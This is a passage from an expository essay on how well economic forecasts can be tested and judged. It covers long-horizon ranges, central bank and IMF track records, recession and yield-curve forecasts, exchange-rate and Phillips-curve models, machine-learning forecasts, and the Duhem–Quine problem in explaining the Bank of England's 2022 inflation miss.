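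Agreement between two long-run forecast ranges is weak evidence that either is right. Müller and Watson's 80% Bayesian range for growth over 75 years was about the same as one the CBO had published in 2005. Müller and Watson attribute this to two CBO mistakes that happened to cancel out. The CBO ignored the uncertainty in its estimates of average growth and volatility, which made its range too narrow, and a slight tendency for slow periods to be followed by fast ones, which made it too wide. *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* (Chudý, Karmakar and Wu, 2019) reports simulations in which one family of ranges contained the outcome only half as often as it should have when shocks took a very long time to fade.

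The largest check on real economies is *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024), which backtested six simple models on 136 series from mostly rich countries, each covering about 150 years. For variables that tend to return to an average, such as GDP growth, the autoregressive (AR) model's 68% ranges contained the outcome 70% of the time at 10 years, 66% at 25 and 54% at 50 (medians across the series). For persistent variables such as interest rates, a random walk, which predicts no change, did about as well at 10 years. The paper concludes that reasonably reliable ranges are available up to 25 years ahead, but none of the models tested is reliable at 50.

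The conclusion about fifty years rests on little data. Each series contains at most ten separate ten-year windows, four 25-year windows and two fifty-year windows. With two windows, even a perfect 68% range would miss both times in about one series out of ten. The low median at fifty years is harder to attribute to chance, but many of the countries went through the same wars and depressions, so the series are far from independent. Lunsford and West chose 68% ranges because outcomes should fall outside 90% or 95% ranges too rarely to test with so little data. This record therefore cannot show how well such models predict the extreme outcomes that matter most to a pension fund.

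Using other countries' histories can narrow long-horizon forecasts somewhat. Müller, Stock and Watson (2022), in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, combined more than a century of data on many countries and obtained narrower forecast ranges than they could from one country at a time. Their ranges for the next 100 years were still very wide.

### Extrapolating growth

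Many long-run forecasts simply extend a country's recent growth. Optimistic forecasts for China and India prompted the economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers to examine how well this works in a 2014 paper. Across countries, the correlation between growth in one decade and the next was roughly 0.2 to 0.4, so past growth accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in later growth. Fast growers mostly fell back towards the world average.

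If growth rates in successive decades have a correlation of 0.3 and the same spread, the forecast for a country that grew by 8% a year when the average was 2% is 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.8% a year in the next decade. This rule describes an average across countries, and individual countries can depart from it for a long time. China's growth slowed after 2014, from between 7% and 8% a year to about 5% on official figures, but stayed well above the rule's forecast.

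Forecasts of Soviet growth are a famous example of this kind of extrapolation. David Levy and Sandra Peart, who study the history of economics, traced them through successive editions of American textbooks. The 1961 edition of Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, the leading textbook of its day, suggested that Soviet national income might overtake that of the United States as early as 1984 and probably would by 1997. The 1980 edition changed those dates to 2002 and 2012. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its national income was still far below that of the United States.

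Such dates depend heavily on the assumed difference in growth rates. An economy half the size of another catches up in 23 years if it grows 3 points a year faster, in 35 years if it grows 2 points faster, and never if the gap in growth rates closes. Moving the dates also hid the failure. In both editions the earliest date was a little over twenty years away, so a student who owned only the later edition would have seen a forecast that nobody could yet check.

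Readers could have checked the forecast well before 1997. If the Soviet economy had started at half the size of the American economy and grown 2 or 3 percentage points faster a year, it would have reached 73% to 88% of American size by 1980, nineteen years into the forecast. A long-run forecast usually implies a path, and if the forecaster publishes that path, others can check it within a few years. An early match does not prove that the forecast will come true, but a large miss after nineteen years is strong evidence against it.

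### Long-run claims that can still be tested

Some ratios move so slowly that they stay predictable for longer than growth or inflation. For the ratio of investment to GDP, Lunsford and West's median estimate of the AR coefficient is 0.96. At that value, the predictable share of the ratio's variance is 44% at ten years and 9% at thirty, compared with 1% at ten years for a coefficient of 0.8. The same persistence makes the forecast harder to check, because a deviation takes about 17 years to halve and sixty years of data contain few complete swings. Some of their estimates are 1 or very close to it, and at exactly 1 the ratio has no average to return to.

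A claim that two variables stay in proportion can be correct even when neither is predictable. Suppose a model forecasts income and consumption thirty years ahead. Each forecast may be off by 14%, but if households keep spending a similar share of their income, the errors will be nearly equal and the ratio will be about right. A model that forecasts the two separately might put consumption far above income. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Cointegration and Long-Horizon Forecasting*, showed that standard accuracy measures give the first model no advantage at long horizons, because they score each variable's error but not whether the forecasts fit together. A test of the claim about proportions should therefore score the ratio itself.

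A forecast can also set a bound. "US output per head will not grow by more than 4% a year on average over the next 25 years" doesn't predict a specific growth rate, but a single 25-year period could contradict it. As with any forecast, a bound is a weak test if it rules out little. Müller and Watson's 90% ranges for the next 25 years stop at 3.0%, so a bound of 4% would barely test their method. A claim that growth will stay below 2% would be a much better test.

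Predictions about many countries at once appear to solve the shortage of data, since one decade then provides a hundred results instead of one. The difficulty is that countries share shocks. The financial crisis of 2008 made growth forecasts too optimistic almost everywhere, so a forecaster who happened to be gloomy that year would have won in dozens of countries for one reason. If the differences in squared error for n countries have equal variances and a correlation of r with one another, their average is as precise as an average over

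n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

independent countries. With r = 0.3, 29 countries count as 3.1 and 127 countries as 3.3, and no number of countries can count as more than 1 ÷ 0.3. Six decades of data on 127 countries then provide about 20 independent results, well short of the 47 needed above. If r is only 0.1, they provide about 56, which is enough. Whether cross-country evidence can settle a long-run question therefore depends heavily on how closely the countries' errors move together.

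*Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data* (Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues, 2022) develops versions of the Diebold–Mariano test that allow for these common shocks. It finds little difference in accuracy between growth forecasts by the OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016, but a significant difference between the IMF's inflation forecasts for 127 countries and a random walk, especially before the financial crisis. Both comparisons showed strong evidence of common shocks, so a test that treated the countries as independent would have overstated its precision. The tests apply to any horizon, although these forecasts did not extend decades ahead.

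A scorer can remove part of the problem by testing predictions about differences between countries. Pritchett and Summers's result, for example, concerns which countries grow faster than others. A world recession that lowers growth equally everywhere leaves those differences unchanged. But most shocks affect countries unevenly. A jump in oil prices helps exporters and hurts importers, so the errors for exporters such as Norway and Saudi Arabia may still move together. A scorer should count such a group as closer to one result than to several.

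## What the forecasting records show

The Bank of England's January 2026 evaluation covers its forecasts for 2015 to 2025. Staff compared them with the figures available three years after each period, or with the latest figures where three years had not yet passed. The table gives the RMSEs, in percentage points, before and after the pandemic.

| Variable | Years | Current quarter | 1 year ahead | 2 years | 3 years |
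|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 2015–19 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Inflation | 2022–25 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| GDP growth | 2015–19 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| GDP growth | 2022–25 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Wage growth | 2015–19 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Wage growth | 2022–25 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Unemployment rate | 2015–19 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Unemployment rate | 2022–25 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

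The typical error in the inflation forecasts grew sixfold at one year, as mentioned earlier, and eight- to tenfold at two and three years. Most of the increase came from forecasts that were too low. In 2022–25 inflation was on average 3.9 percentage points above the two-year forecast, and this average error accounts for over 60% of the mean squared error. Nearly all of the average error comes from a single surge in prices, partly set off by rising energy costs, so the repeated errors are closer to one failure than to a dozen separate ones.

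The Bank's pre-pandemic unemployment forecasts are arguably stronger evidence of a fault in its models. Unemployment was on average 1.0 percentage point lower than the Bank had forecast three years earlier, and the RMSE was 1.1, so most of the error was in the same direction. No shock on the scale of 2022 hit the economy in those years. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Office had pointed out the same tendency in 2015, and it continued.

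### The Bank against simpler methods

The next table divides the RMSE of each alternative by the Bank's, so a figure above 1 means the Bank was more accurate. The vector autoregression is Bayesian and pulls its coefficients towards simple values to limit estimation error. COMPASS is the Bank's DSGE model, run without judgemental adjustments.

| Variable | Alternative | Current quarter | 1 year ahead | 2 years | 3 years |
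|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | AR model | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Inflation | Vector autoregression | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Inflation | COMPASS | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Inflation | Outside forecasters | – | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GDP growth | AR model | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GDP growth | Vector autoregression | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GDP growth | COMPASS | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
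| GDP growth | Outside forecasters | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth | AR model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth | Vector autoregression | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Wage growth | COMPASS | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment rate | AR model | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Unemployment rate | Outside forecasters | – | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The large ratios for the current quarter mostly reflect the Bank's more up-to-date data. At one year, the AR model's RMSE for inflation was 1.2 times the Bank's, or about 2.9 points against 2.4. Part of the Bank's lead at one year may also come from its better starting point. COMPASS and the vector autoregression came closer to the Bank than the AR model did, and unlike the AR model, they were given the staff's near-term forecasts. At two and three years, the AR model and the Bank were equally accurate.

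COMPASS's inflation forecasts were as accurate as the Bank's one year ahead, and their errors were about 10% smaller two and three years ahead. However, staff had revised this version of COMPASS after the 2022 energy shock, so the result doesn't show that it would have beaten the Bank at the time. Its one-year errors for wages were nearly twice the Bank's.

The Bank's forecasts were most clearly worse than the AR model's on unemployment, where the AR model's errors were 20% smaller at one year and 70% smaller for the current quarter. The Bank attributes part of this gap to the government's repeated extensions of the pandemic furlough scheme. Each time, the Bank's forecasts assumed that the scheme would end as announced and that unemployment would then rise.

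The inflation ratios mainly reflect how each method handled the surge. The years 2015–19 account for almost half the quarters in the sample but only about 3% of the Bank's total squared error at the one-year horizon. The evaluation therefore can't show which method would be best in another calm decade.

### Other central banks and the IMF

The European Central Bank (ECB) has a similar record. In *The empirical performance of ECB/Eurosystem staff inflation projections since 2000*, Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2024) report an RMSE for euro-area inflation of 0.7 percentage points one quarter ahead, 2.4 at four quarters and 2.7 at eight, for the twelve years to early 2024. They compared the projections with the Consensus Economics survey and with forecasts implied by the prices of inflation-linked financial contracts. Four quarters ahead, the RMSEs of all three were within 1% of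 one another over the longest samples available. No difference at any horizon was significant on a standard Diebold–Mariano test.

Those comparisons show that the ECB forecasts about as well as other well-informed forecasters. Chahad and colleagues did not include a simple rule such as an AR model, so we can't tell from their results whether any of these forecasters has skill.

Forecasts improved as inflation settled, but their accuracy in 2025 was little guide to the following year. According to the ECB's *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026), successive forecasts of average inflation in 2025 stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the outcome. Then war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, and in June 2026 the staff expected their one-year-ahead forecast for the second quarter to turn out 1.5 percentage points too low.

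The same document shows how the choice of outcome measure affects a growth forecasting record. The forecast for euro-area growth in the first quarter of 2026 looked far too high because Irish GDP fell sharply, owing to activities of multinational companies that have little to do with the Irish economy. When the staff replaced Irish GDP with a measure of domestic spending, euro-area growth was 0.1 percentage points above their December forecast.

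The Czech central bank's record is also close to those of its peers. Moučka, Pokorný and Vivodíková (2026), in *Assessment of the fulfilment of the 2024 forecasts*, found that the bank's 2024 inflation errors were small by its historical standards. Its forecasts of 2024 inflation were more accurate than the average of other institutions in the first half of 2024 and matched it in the second. Its forecasts of 2025 inflation were slightly less accurate than the average.

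Central Banking's *Central banks predict growth more accurately than inflation* reports on a 2026 survey of 31 central banks, in which 61% considered their 2025 growth errors roughly in line with their historical average and 48% said the same of inflation. The headline doesn't follow from these figures, because a bank whose errors differed from its average may have done better than usual. For both variables, more of the banks whose errors differed reported smaller errors than larger ones.

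The IMF publishes growth forecasts up to five years ahead for most of the world. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts, 2004–17* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found little bias in the short-term forecasts, which were about as accurate as the Consensus Economics average. The forecasts for two to five years ahead tended to be too high, and in up to half of the countries they were less accurate than assuming that growth would equal its recent average.

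Sholomytskyi (2026), in *Looking for Underlying Structure in WEO Forecasts*, finds that this optimism persisted in forecasts for 29 economies between 1999 and 2023. The forecasts also understate how much countries' growth rates move together, and in particular make too little use of growth in the United States and China. Forecasters who underestimate these links will tend to miss the years when many countries slow down at once.

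### Recessions called in advance

Forecasters can miss every recession and still have respectable average errors, because recessions are uncommon. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) counts recessions separately, defining a recession as a calendar year in which output fell. Its sample of 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 has 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or 12%. A forecast of negative growth for a year counts as a prediction of recession.

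| Forecast made in | Recessions called by consensus | Called by IMF | False alarms by consensus | False alarms by IMF | Average consensus error in recessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 6 | 8 | 14 | −5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 17 | 18 | 11 | −4.8 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 81 | 27 | 24 | −2.0 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 113 | 33 | 27 | −0.4 |

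Consensus forecasts made in April of the preceding year predicted 5 of the 153 recessions, missed 148 and raised 8 false alarms. That is 156 mistakes, compared with 153 for a rule of never forecasting a recession. By April of the recession year, the consensus made 96 mistakes, clearly fewer than the rule, but some of the recessions had already begun. This comparison treats a missed recession and a false alarm as equally bad, which few governments would do.

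The early calls were rare but informative. Five of the 13 (38%) came true, about three times the rate at which recessions occurred. Forecasters may also have seen danger in the recessions they missed. Someone who sees a 70% chance of 3% growth and a 30% chance of a 2% fall will publish an average of 1.5% growth, which counts as a missed recession if output falls. A record of stated probabilities would be a fairer test of whether forecasters recognised the risk.

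Forecasts were better for the 83 recessions from the Great Recession onwards than for the 70 earlier ones. The consensus forecast in April of the recession year missed 24 of the later recessions, compared with 45 of the earlier ones. But many of the later recessions happened in 2009, when the financial crisis was already several months old by April. Because these recessions were part of one worldwide slump, dozens of correct forecasts are weak evidence of greater skill.

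An and colleagues considered whether forecasters lacked information or were reluctant to announce bad news. They lean towards lack of information because forecasters also missed booms, which such reluctance can't explain. Even in December of a boom year, forecasts were about 1.5 points too low. An and colleagues also find that forecasters revise too slowly. In *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts*, a later study of IMF forecasts for over 150 countries, Aktuğ and Rezghi conclude instead that the IMF generally overreacts to news, though it responds to bad news in a more measured way.

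### The recession that did not come

The yield curve has a better reputation for predicting recessions. It compares interest rates on long-term and short-term government debt. The term spread, the long rate minus the short rate, is usually positive. When investors expect the central bank to cut rates, often because they expect a weak economy, long rates can fall below short ones and the curve "inverts".

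The New York Fed's *Probability of US Recession Predicted by Treasury Spread* turns the gap between ten-year and three-month rates into a probability of recession twelve months later. Its equation, estimated on data from 1959 to 2009, is approximately

probability = Φ(−0.533 − 0.633 × spread)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Economists call this a probit model. The spread of 0.78 points in July 2026 gives a probability of 15% for July 2027. In May 2023 the spread was about −1.7, which gave 71% for May 2024.

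According to the committee of economists that dates US recessions, there was none in 2023 or 2024. Output had appeared to fall for two quarters in a row in early 2022, which meets a common textbook definition of a recession. But as the economist Ryan Boyle explained in Fortune (2024), other indicators were healthy, and statisticians later revised one of the two falls to a rise.

The equation's earlier record is less impressive than it looks. Chinn (2026), in *The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024*, estimated a similar model, which adds the short-term interest rate, on data from 1960 to 2018. With a threshold of 33%, it signalled every US recession since 1960 except the pandemic one, which Chinn sets aside as untypical, but most of these recessions were in the data used to fit the model. When Chinn estimated it again on data up to August 2026, it no longer signalled the recessions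 of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09, and it still signalled a recession for 2024 that did not happen.

Menzie Chinn and Laurent Ferrara then looked for what had gone wrong. Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026) summarises their attempts, which include allowing for the extra return that investors demand on long-term debt and adding expected changes in unemployment. The debt-service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, helped most. It raised a measure of fit from 0.26 to 0.57 and removed the false alarm. It did so even when Chinn and Ferrara estimated the equation only on data from before 2020.

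That last result is better evidence than the improved fit, and other economists had proposed the debt-service ratio by 2020. But Chinn and Ferrara chose this revision from several after they knew the outcome. Other countries provide a partial check. Econbrowser's *What Did the German Term Spread Predict for 2024?* (2026) reports that adding the debt-service ratio also removes the false alarm in Germany. Econbrowser's *The Canadian Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026) reports that it does not do so in Canada. The original Canadian model also missed the 2008 recession.

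The German forecast may not have been wrong. The yield curve implied a 70% probability of recession in Germany, and a 2026 IMF paper describes 2023–24 as "a pronounced recession". But neither the private institute whose dates Chinn uses nor the German Council of Economic Experts has declared one, so whether the forecast counts as correct depends on which source the scorer uses for recession dates.

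A probability of 71% leaves a 29% chance of no recession, so the American miss alone is weak evidence against the equation. The misses elsewhere add little, because central banks almost everywhere were raising rates against the same inflation. Econbrowser's *Does the Yield Curve Still Predict Recessions?*, a guest post on several OECD countries, finds that the curve inverted in 2022 in all of them except Japan, but that recessions did not consistently follow. Coe and Vahey's *Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions* (2025) reports that a yield-spread model still did relatively well at the longer horizons that professional forecasters cover. Their evaluation stops at the end of 2023, so it leaves out most of the false alarm.

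### Nelson and the large American model

Doubts about whether economic theory improves forecasts go back at least to 1972, when Charles Nelson tested the FRB–MIT–Penn model. The Federal Reserve had built this large Keynesian model with economists at two universities. Nelson compared its one-quarter-ahead predictions with those of small equations that predicted each variable only from its own past values. The large model fitted the data from the estimation period better, but the small equations were more accurate for most variables in the following quarters, in the late 1960s.

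Economists disagreed about why Nelson's equations forecast better than the large model. In an interview, *Economic Forecasting in Theory and Practice* (Ericsson 2016), the British econometrician David Hendry says he at first blamed the large model's poor treatment of how variables change over time. He later concluded that he had misread the result. Nelson's equations predicted changes instead of levels, and such equations almost always forecast better after a location shift, a lasting change in the average level of a variable.

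The inflation equation from the first section shows the effect. Suppose average inflation rises permanently from 2% to 5%. With its old coefficients, the equation forecasts 0.8 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8% every year, which is 1.2 points too low. A no-change forecast is 3 points too low in the first year and correct from then on. Its greater accuracy after the first year doesn't come from better economics, so Nelson's result is weaker evidence against economic theory than it first appeared.

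Scoring changes instead of levels can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one forecaster's path for the oil price is $10 too low every month, and another's is alternately $3 too high and $3 too low. The second has the lower RMSE for the price level ($3 against $10), but the first has the lower RMSE for the monthly change (zero against $6). Ericsson found a reversal like this with two real models of oil prices. One had more than four times the other's mean squared error for the price level, but less than half the other's for the change.

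### Exchange rates

In 1983 Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff published the best-known negative result in economic forecasting. They tested three structural models of the dollar's exchange rate, which used variables such as money supplies, incomes and interest rates, along with several statistical methods. They made forecasts one to twelve months ahead for the period from late 1976 to mid-1981. None of the methods consistently beat a forecast of no change.

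Meese and Rogoff (1983) gave the structural exchange-rate models a large advantage by supplying the actual future values of the explanatory variables, which no real forecaster would know. Even so, at twelve months the three models had root mean square errors of roughly 16% to 19% for the dollar against the German mark, compared with 13% for a forecast of no change. The failure therefore came from the estimated relationships, not from bad forecasts of money or interest rates.

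Nelson Mark reported in 1995 that similar variables could predict exchange rates over three or four years, but later work found this result much weaker with more data and stricter tests. In 2005 Yin-Wong Cheung, Menzie Chinn and Antonio Garcia Pascual tested a wider set of models and found none that won consistently across currencies and horizons. In the same year Charles Engel and Kenneth West defended the models. They argued that if an exchange rate depends mostly on what people expect in the distant future, it should behave almost like a random walk even when the model is true, so a correct model would only tie with the no-change forecast.

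In *Exchange Rate Models Are Better Than You Think* (2024), Engel and Steve Pak Yeung Wu explain movements in the dollar against other major currencies with real interest rates, expected inflation, the US trade balance and measures of global risk and demand for liquid assets. Their model fits well in this century but poorly from the 1970s to the 1990s. They attribute the improved fit to better monetary policy, which they argue left less room for self-fulfilling swings in expectations.

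This is a good reply to the claim that exchange rates have no connection with economic conditions. It doesn't overturn the practical lesson of Meese and Rogoff, because the model explains this month's exchange rate with this month's interest rates and appetite for risk. A forecaster using it for next year's exchange rate would first have to predict next year's interest rates and appetite for risk, which are hardly easier to predict.

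### Unemployment as a guide to inflation

The Phillips curve relates inflation to unemployment or some other measure of spare capacity. When unemployment is unusually low, employers compete for workers, so wages and then prices rise faster. In 2001, Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian tested how useful the curve was for forecasting US inflation. They compared its forecasts with the assumption that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the past year.

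Atkeson and Ohanian compared Phillips-curve forecasts with a simple rule that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. For about fifteen years from 1984, the forecasts were no more accurate than the rule. This was true of a textbook equation, more elaborate versions and the Federal Reserve staff's own forecasts. The forecasts were also no better than a coin flip at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall.

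In 2007, James Stock and Mark Watson partly explained why forecasters of US inflation were finding it harder to beat a simple rule even though their errors had shrunk. Inflation had become much less volatile since the mid-1980s, which made errors smaller, but most of the volatility that had disappeared was the predictable part. In a later review, they concluded that the Phillips curve improved forecasts only in some periods. It tended to help when unemployment was more than about 1.5 percentage points from its normal rate, and Atkeson and Ohanian's sample included few such periods.

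Michael Dotsey, Shigeru Fujita and Tom Stark tested this idea formally in 2018. They found that Phillips-curve forecasts sometimes did better when the economy was weak, but that this gain disappeared in data after 1984. By contrast, research on the Bank of England's forecasts from 2011 to 2024 suggests that the Bank may have underestimated how much low unemployment raised inflation, though the Bank warns that this finding is sensitive to the period and to a few extreme observations. Anyone who wants to use unemployment to forecast inflation therefore needs to say beforehand when they expect it to help.

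### DSGE forecasts

By the late 2000s several studies had found that DSGE models forecast as accurately as statistical models and central bank staff. Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak asked in 2010 whether any of these forecasts were good. They estimated a standard DSGE model of the US economy on the data available at each date from 1992 to the mid-2000s and compared its forecasts with those of the Federal Reserve's staff and a statistical model.

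The DSGE model was competitive with the other two, but all three forecast inflation and growth very poorly. When Edge and Gürkaynak regressed outcomes on forecasts, the forecasts explained very little of the variation, so assuming a constant would have been nearly as accurate. They pointed out that successful monetary policy should itself make inflation hard to predict.

Gürkaynak returned to the question in 2013 with Burçin Kısacıkoğlu and Barbara Rossi, and found that no method was consistently the most accurate. For output growth, simple AR models tended to be most accurate at short horizons and the DSGE model at long ones, while for inflation the ranking was reversed. The rankings also changed over time.

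The New York Fed has since built up a record of DSGE forecasts made in advance, which avoids the main weakness of backtests. In *DSGE Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (2019), Michael Cai, Marco Del Negro and colleagues evaluated those made during the slow recovery after 2008. The model was about as accurate as private forecasters, and notably better on growth than the median projection of the Federal Reserve's policymakers, who repeatedly expected a faster recovery. Cai and colleagues attribute its success to its financial sector, which slows the model's recovery after a crisis. The evaluation covers only one recovery, however, and this feature might not help in a downturn with a different cause.

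### Machine learning and language models

Machine-learning methods can pick up nonlinear relationships, such as an effect of unemployment on inflation that appears only when unemployment is very low. A random forest, for example, averages many decision trees, each of which splits past data using yes-or-no questions. Marcelo Medeiros and colleagues reported in 2021 that random forests forecast US inflation between 1990 and 2015 more accurately than AR and no-change benchmarks, with mean squared errors up to about 30% lower.

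Unlike a language model, a random forest trained only on earlier figures can't reproduce the outcome from its training data, but the researcher can still choose the method with the outcome in mind. In *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap*, published in 2025, Philippe Goulet Coulombe trained a neural network on data from before the pandemic, and it captured the rise in US inflation in 2021. He had already seen that rise when he circulated the first version in early 2022. The result shows that older data contained a usable warning, but not that anyone would have picked it out in 2020.

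A test on euro-area inflation by Michele Lenza, Inès Moutachaker and Joan Paredes gave more modest results. Their version of a random forest, which forecasts a range of outcomes, was competitive with good linear models and surveys of professional forecasters, but not clearly better. Its central forecasts were very similar to the ECB's. Lenza and colleagues suggest that ECB staff may already use judgement to account for the nonlinear relationships that their mostly linear models leave out.

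The memorization problem described earlier rules out most published backtests of language models on economic data. Some newer models trained on large collections of time series have the same problem, since those collections can include the US economic series that researchers then use as a test. That leaves forecasts of outcomes after the end of training, and there can't be many for any one model. If the training data ended two years ago, quarterly forecasts made one year ahead from that date on include only five whose outcomes are known, and their periods overlap. That is far too few to detect a real difference in accuracy, and the developer will probably have replaced the model before there are enough.

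ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, consists of many questions about future events, including whether an economic or financial series will be higher on a given date. In its first published results, from 2024, people with an exceptional forecasting record clearly beat the best language model. The gap was smaller by October 2025, when the best model's Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, was 0.101 after an adjustment for difficulty, against 0.081 for the human group.

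Language models have improved much since then, so these scores are a poor guide to the newest ones. The questions cover politics and other subjects as well as economics, and most of the economic ones look only weeks or months ahead, so the scores can't show whether a language model would forecast next year's inflation better than an AR equation.

### Where models beat simple rules

The final table lists the comparisons above that used a simple rule. "Wins" means fewer or smaller errors, not necessarily a statistically significant difference. The Bank of England's and IMF's results are for their published forecasts, which include judgement.

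| Variable and sample | Horizon | Simple rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK inflation, 2015–25 | 1 year | AR model | Bank and COMPASS win, with errors about a sixth smaller |
| UK inflation, 2015–25 | 2–3 years | AR model | Bank ties, revised COMPASS wins slightly |
| US inflation, 1984–99 | 1 year | Same as last year | Phillips curve does no better |
| UK GDP growth, 2015–25 | 1 year | AR model | Bank wins, COMPASS ties |
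| UK GDP growth, 2015–25 | 2–3 years | AR model | Bank and COMPASS tie |
| GDP growth in many countries, 2004–17 | 2–5 years | Recent average | IMF loses in up to half of countries |
| UK wage growth, 2015–25 | 1 year | AR model | Bank ties, COMPASS loses |
| UK unemployment, 2015–25 | Up to 1 year | AR model | Bank loses |
| UK unemployment, 2015–25 | 2–3 years | AR model | Bank wins |
| Dollar exchange rates, 1976–81 | 1–12 months | No change | Structural models tie or lose |
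| Recessions in 63 countries, 1992–2014 | From April of the year before | Never forecast one | Consensus loses narrowly |
| Recessions in 63 countries, 1992–2014 | From April of the same year | Never forecast one | Consensus wins |

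## What a failed or successful forecast says about the model

UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in October 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's forecasts of mid-2021. This error does not by itself show that the Bank's models were wrong, because the forecasters had assumed much lower gas prices than those that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Even a perfect model of the British economy would have produced a wrong forecast from that assumption.

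### The Duhem–Quine problem

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment can never test one hypothesis in isolation, "but only a whole group of hypotheses". When the result contradicts the prediction, at least one of these hypotheses is false, but the experiment does not show which. The American philosopher Willard Quine defended a broader version in 1953, and philosophers now call the argument the Duhem–Quine thesis.

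Sawyer, Beed and Sankey (1997), in *Underdetermination in Economics*, set it out in symbols. If a hypothesis H on its own implied an observation O, then failing to observe O would refute H. In practice, O follows only from H together with auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ:

(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) → O

A failed prediction therefore shows only that the items in brackets are not all true.

For an inflation forecast, H might be the claim that the model's equations describe how firms set prices. The auxiliary assumptions are that statisticians measured inflation correctly, that energy prices, interest rates and taxes followed the paths the forecaster assumed, that any add factors were sound, and that no large new shock arrived. An economist can test some of these separately, but each test requires its own assumptions. For example, a test of whether one year's error is related to the next year's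 usually requires the assumption that the errors follow a particular distribution.

We cannot tell by logic alone which assumption made a forecast miss, but we can use probabilities to work out which is more likely to be wrong. Suppose an economist thinks an equation has a 90% chance of being right and the assumed energy price has an independent 50% chance. For simplicity, suppose also that a large miss is certain if either is wrong and impossible if both are right. The chance of a miss is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. After a miss, the probability that the energy price assumption was wrong rises from 50% to 0.50 ÷ 0.55 = 91%, and the probability that the equation was wrong rises from 10% to 0.10 ÷ 0.55 = 18%.

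The economist can then look up the energy price. If the price was what the forecast assumed, the equation must be wrong. If it was different, the probability that the equation is wrong goes back to 10%, because the energy price alone would have caused a miss. To learn more about the equation, the economist has to work out how large a miss the energy price should have caused.

### Rerunning the model with what happened

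The usual way to do this is to run the model again with the actual energy prices, interest rates and other conditioning paths. This splits the error in two:

outcome − published forecast = (rerun − published forecast) + (outcome − rerun)

The first part comes from the assumptions. The second comes from the model, the forecaster's judgement and any other shocks.

Suppose the inflation equation from the first section also has an energy term, so that each 1% rise in energy prices adds 0.04 points to inflation. Inflation is 4%, and the forecaster assumes that energy prices will not change. The forecast is 0.8 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2%. Energy prices then rise by 50% and inflation is 6%, so the forecast is 2.8 points too low. With the actual energy price, the equation gives 3.2 + 0.04 × 50 = 5.2%. The wrong assumption therefore accounts for 2.0 points of the error. The remaining 0.8 points are less than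 one standard error for this equation.

A rerun can also show that a successful forecast was lucky. If inflation had turned out to be 3.3%, the published forecast would have looked excellent, but the equation's forecast using the true energy price would have been 1.9 points too high. That would mean either that the equation exaggerates the effect of energy prices or that something else happened to offset it.

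A weakness of this method is that the rerun relies on the model being tested. If a 1% rise in energy prices really adds 0.08 points to inflation, rather than the model's 0.04, then energy added 4 points but the rerun attributes only 2 to it. If the economist raises the coefficient to 0.056 after seeing the miss, the rerun explains the whole error. This is another reason to save the model at the time of the forecast.

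### The UK miss of 2022

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of the year and then return gradually towards 2%. It forecast 2.6% for the fourth quarter of 2022, but inflation in that quarter was 10.8%, an error of 8.2 percentage points. The table shows the Bank's estimates of what caused the error.

| Source of the error | Percentage points |
|---|---|
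| Energy prices above the assumed path | about 4 |
| World export prices above forecast, with their usual effect on UK prices | almost 1 |
| A larger and faster effect of world export prices than usual | about 2 |
| Remainder | about 1 |

The error in the first row came mainly from the assumed gas price. The Bank took its figure for the third quarter of 2022 from financial markets, and it was 77% below the actual price.

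However, staff calculated the 4 points with the DSGE model they had revised after the energy shock, so the figure does not show that the 2021 version could have explained as much.

The third row counts against the models in use at the time, even though the shock came from abroad, because they would have missed these 2 points even if the forecasters had known world export prices exactly. This figure is less certain than the first two because staff estimated it from the components of inflation instead of from a rerun. Higher interest rates were holding inflation down, so the other influences in the remainder must have added somewhat more than 1 point. The Bank suggests that firms and households may set prices and wages differently when inflation is high, which its core models cannot represent because they are linear.

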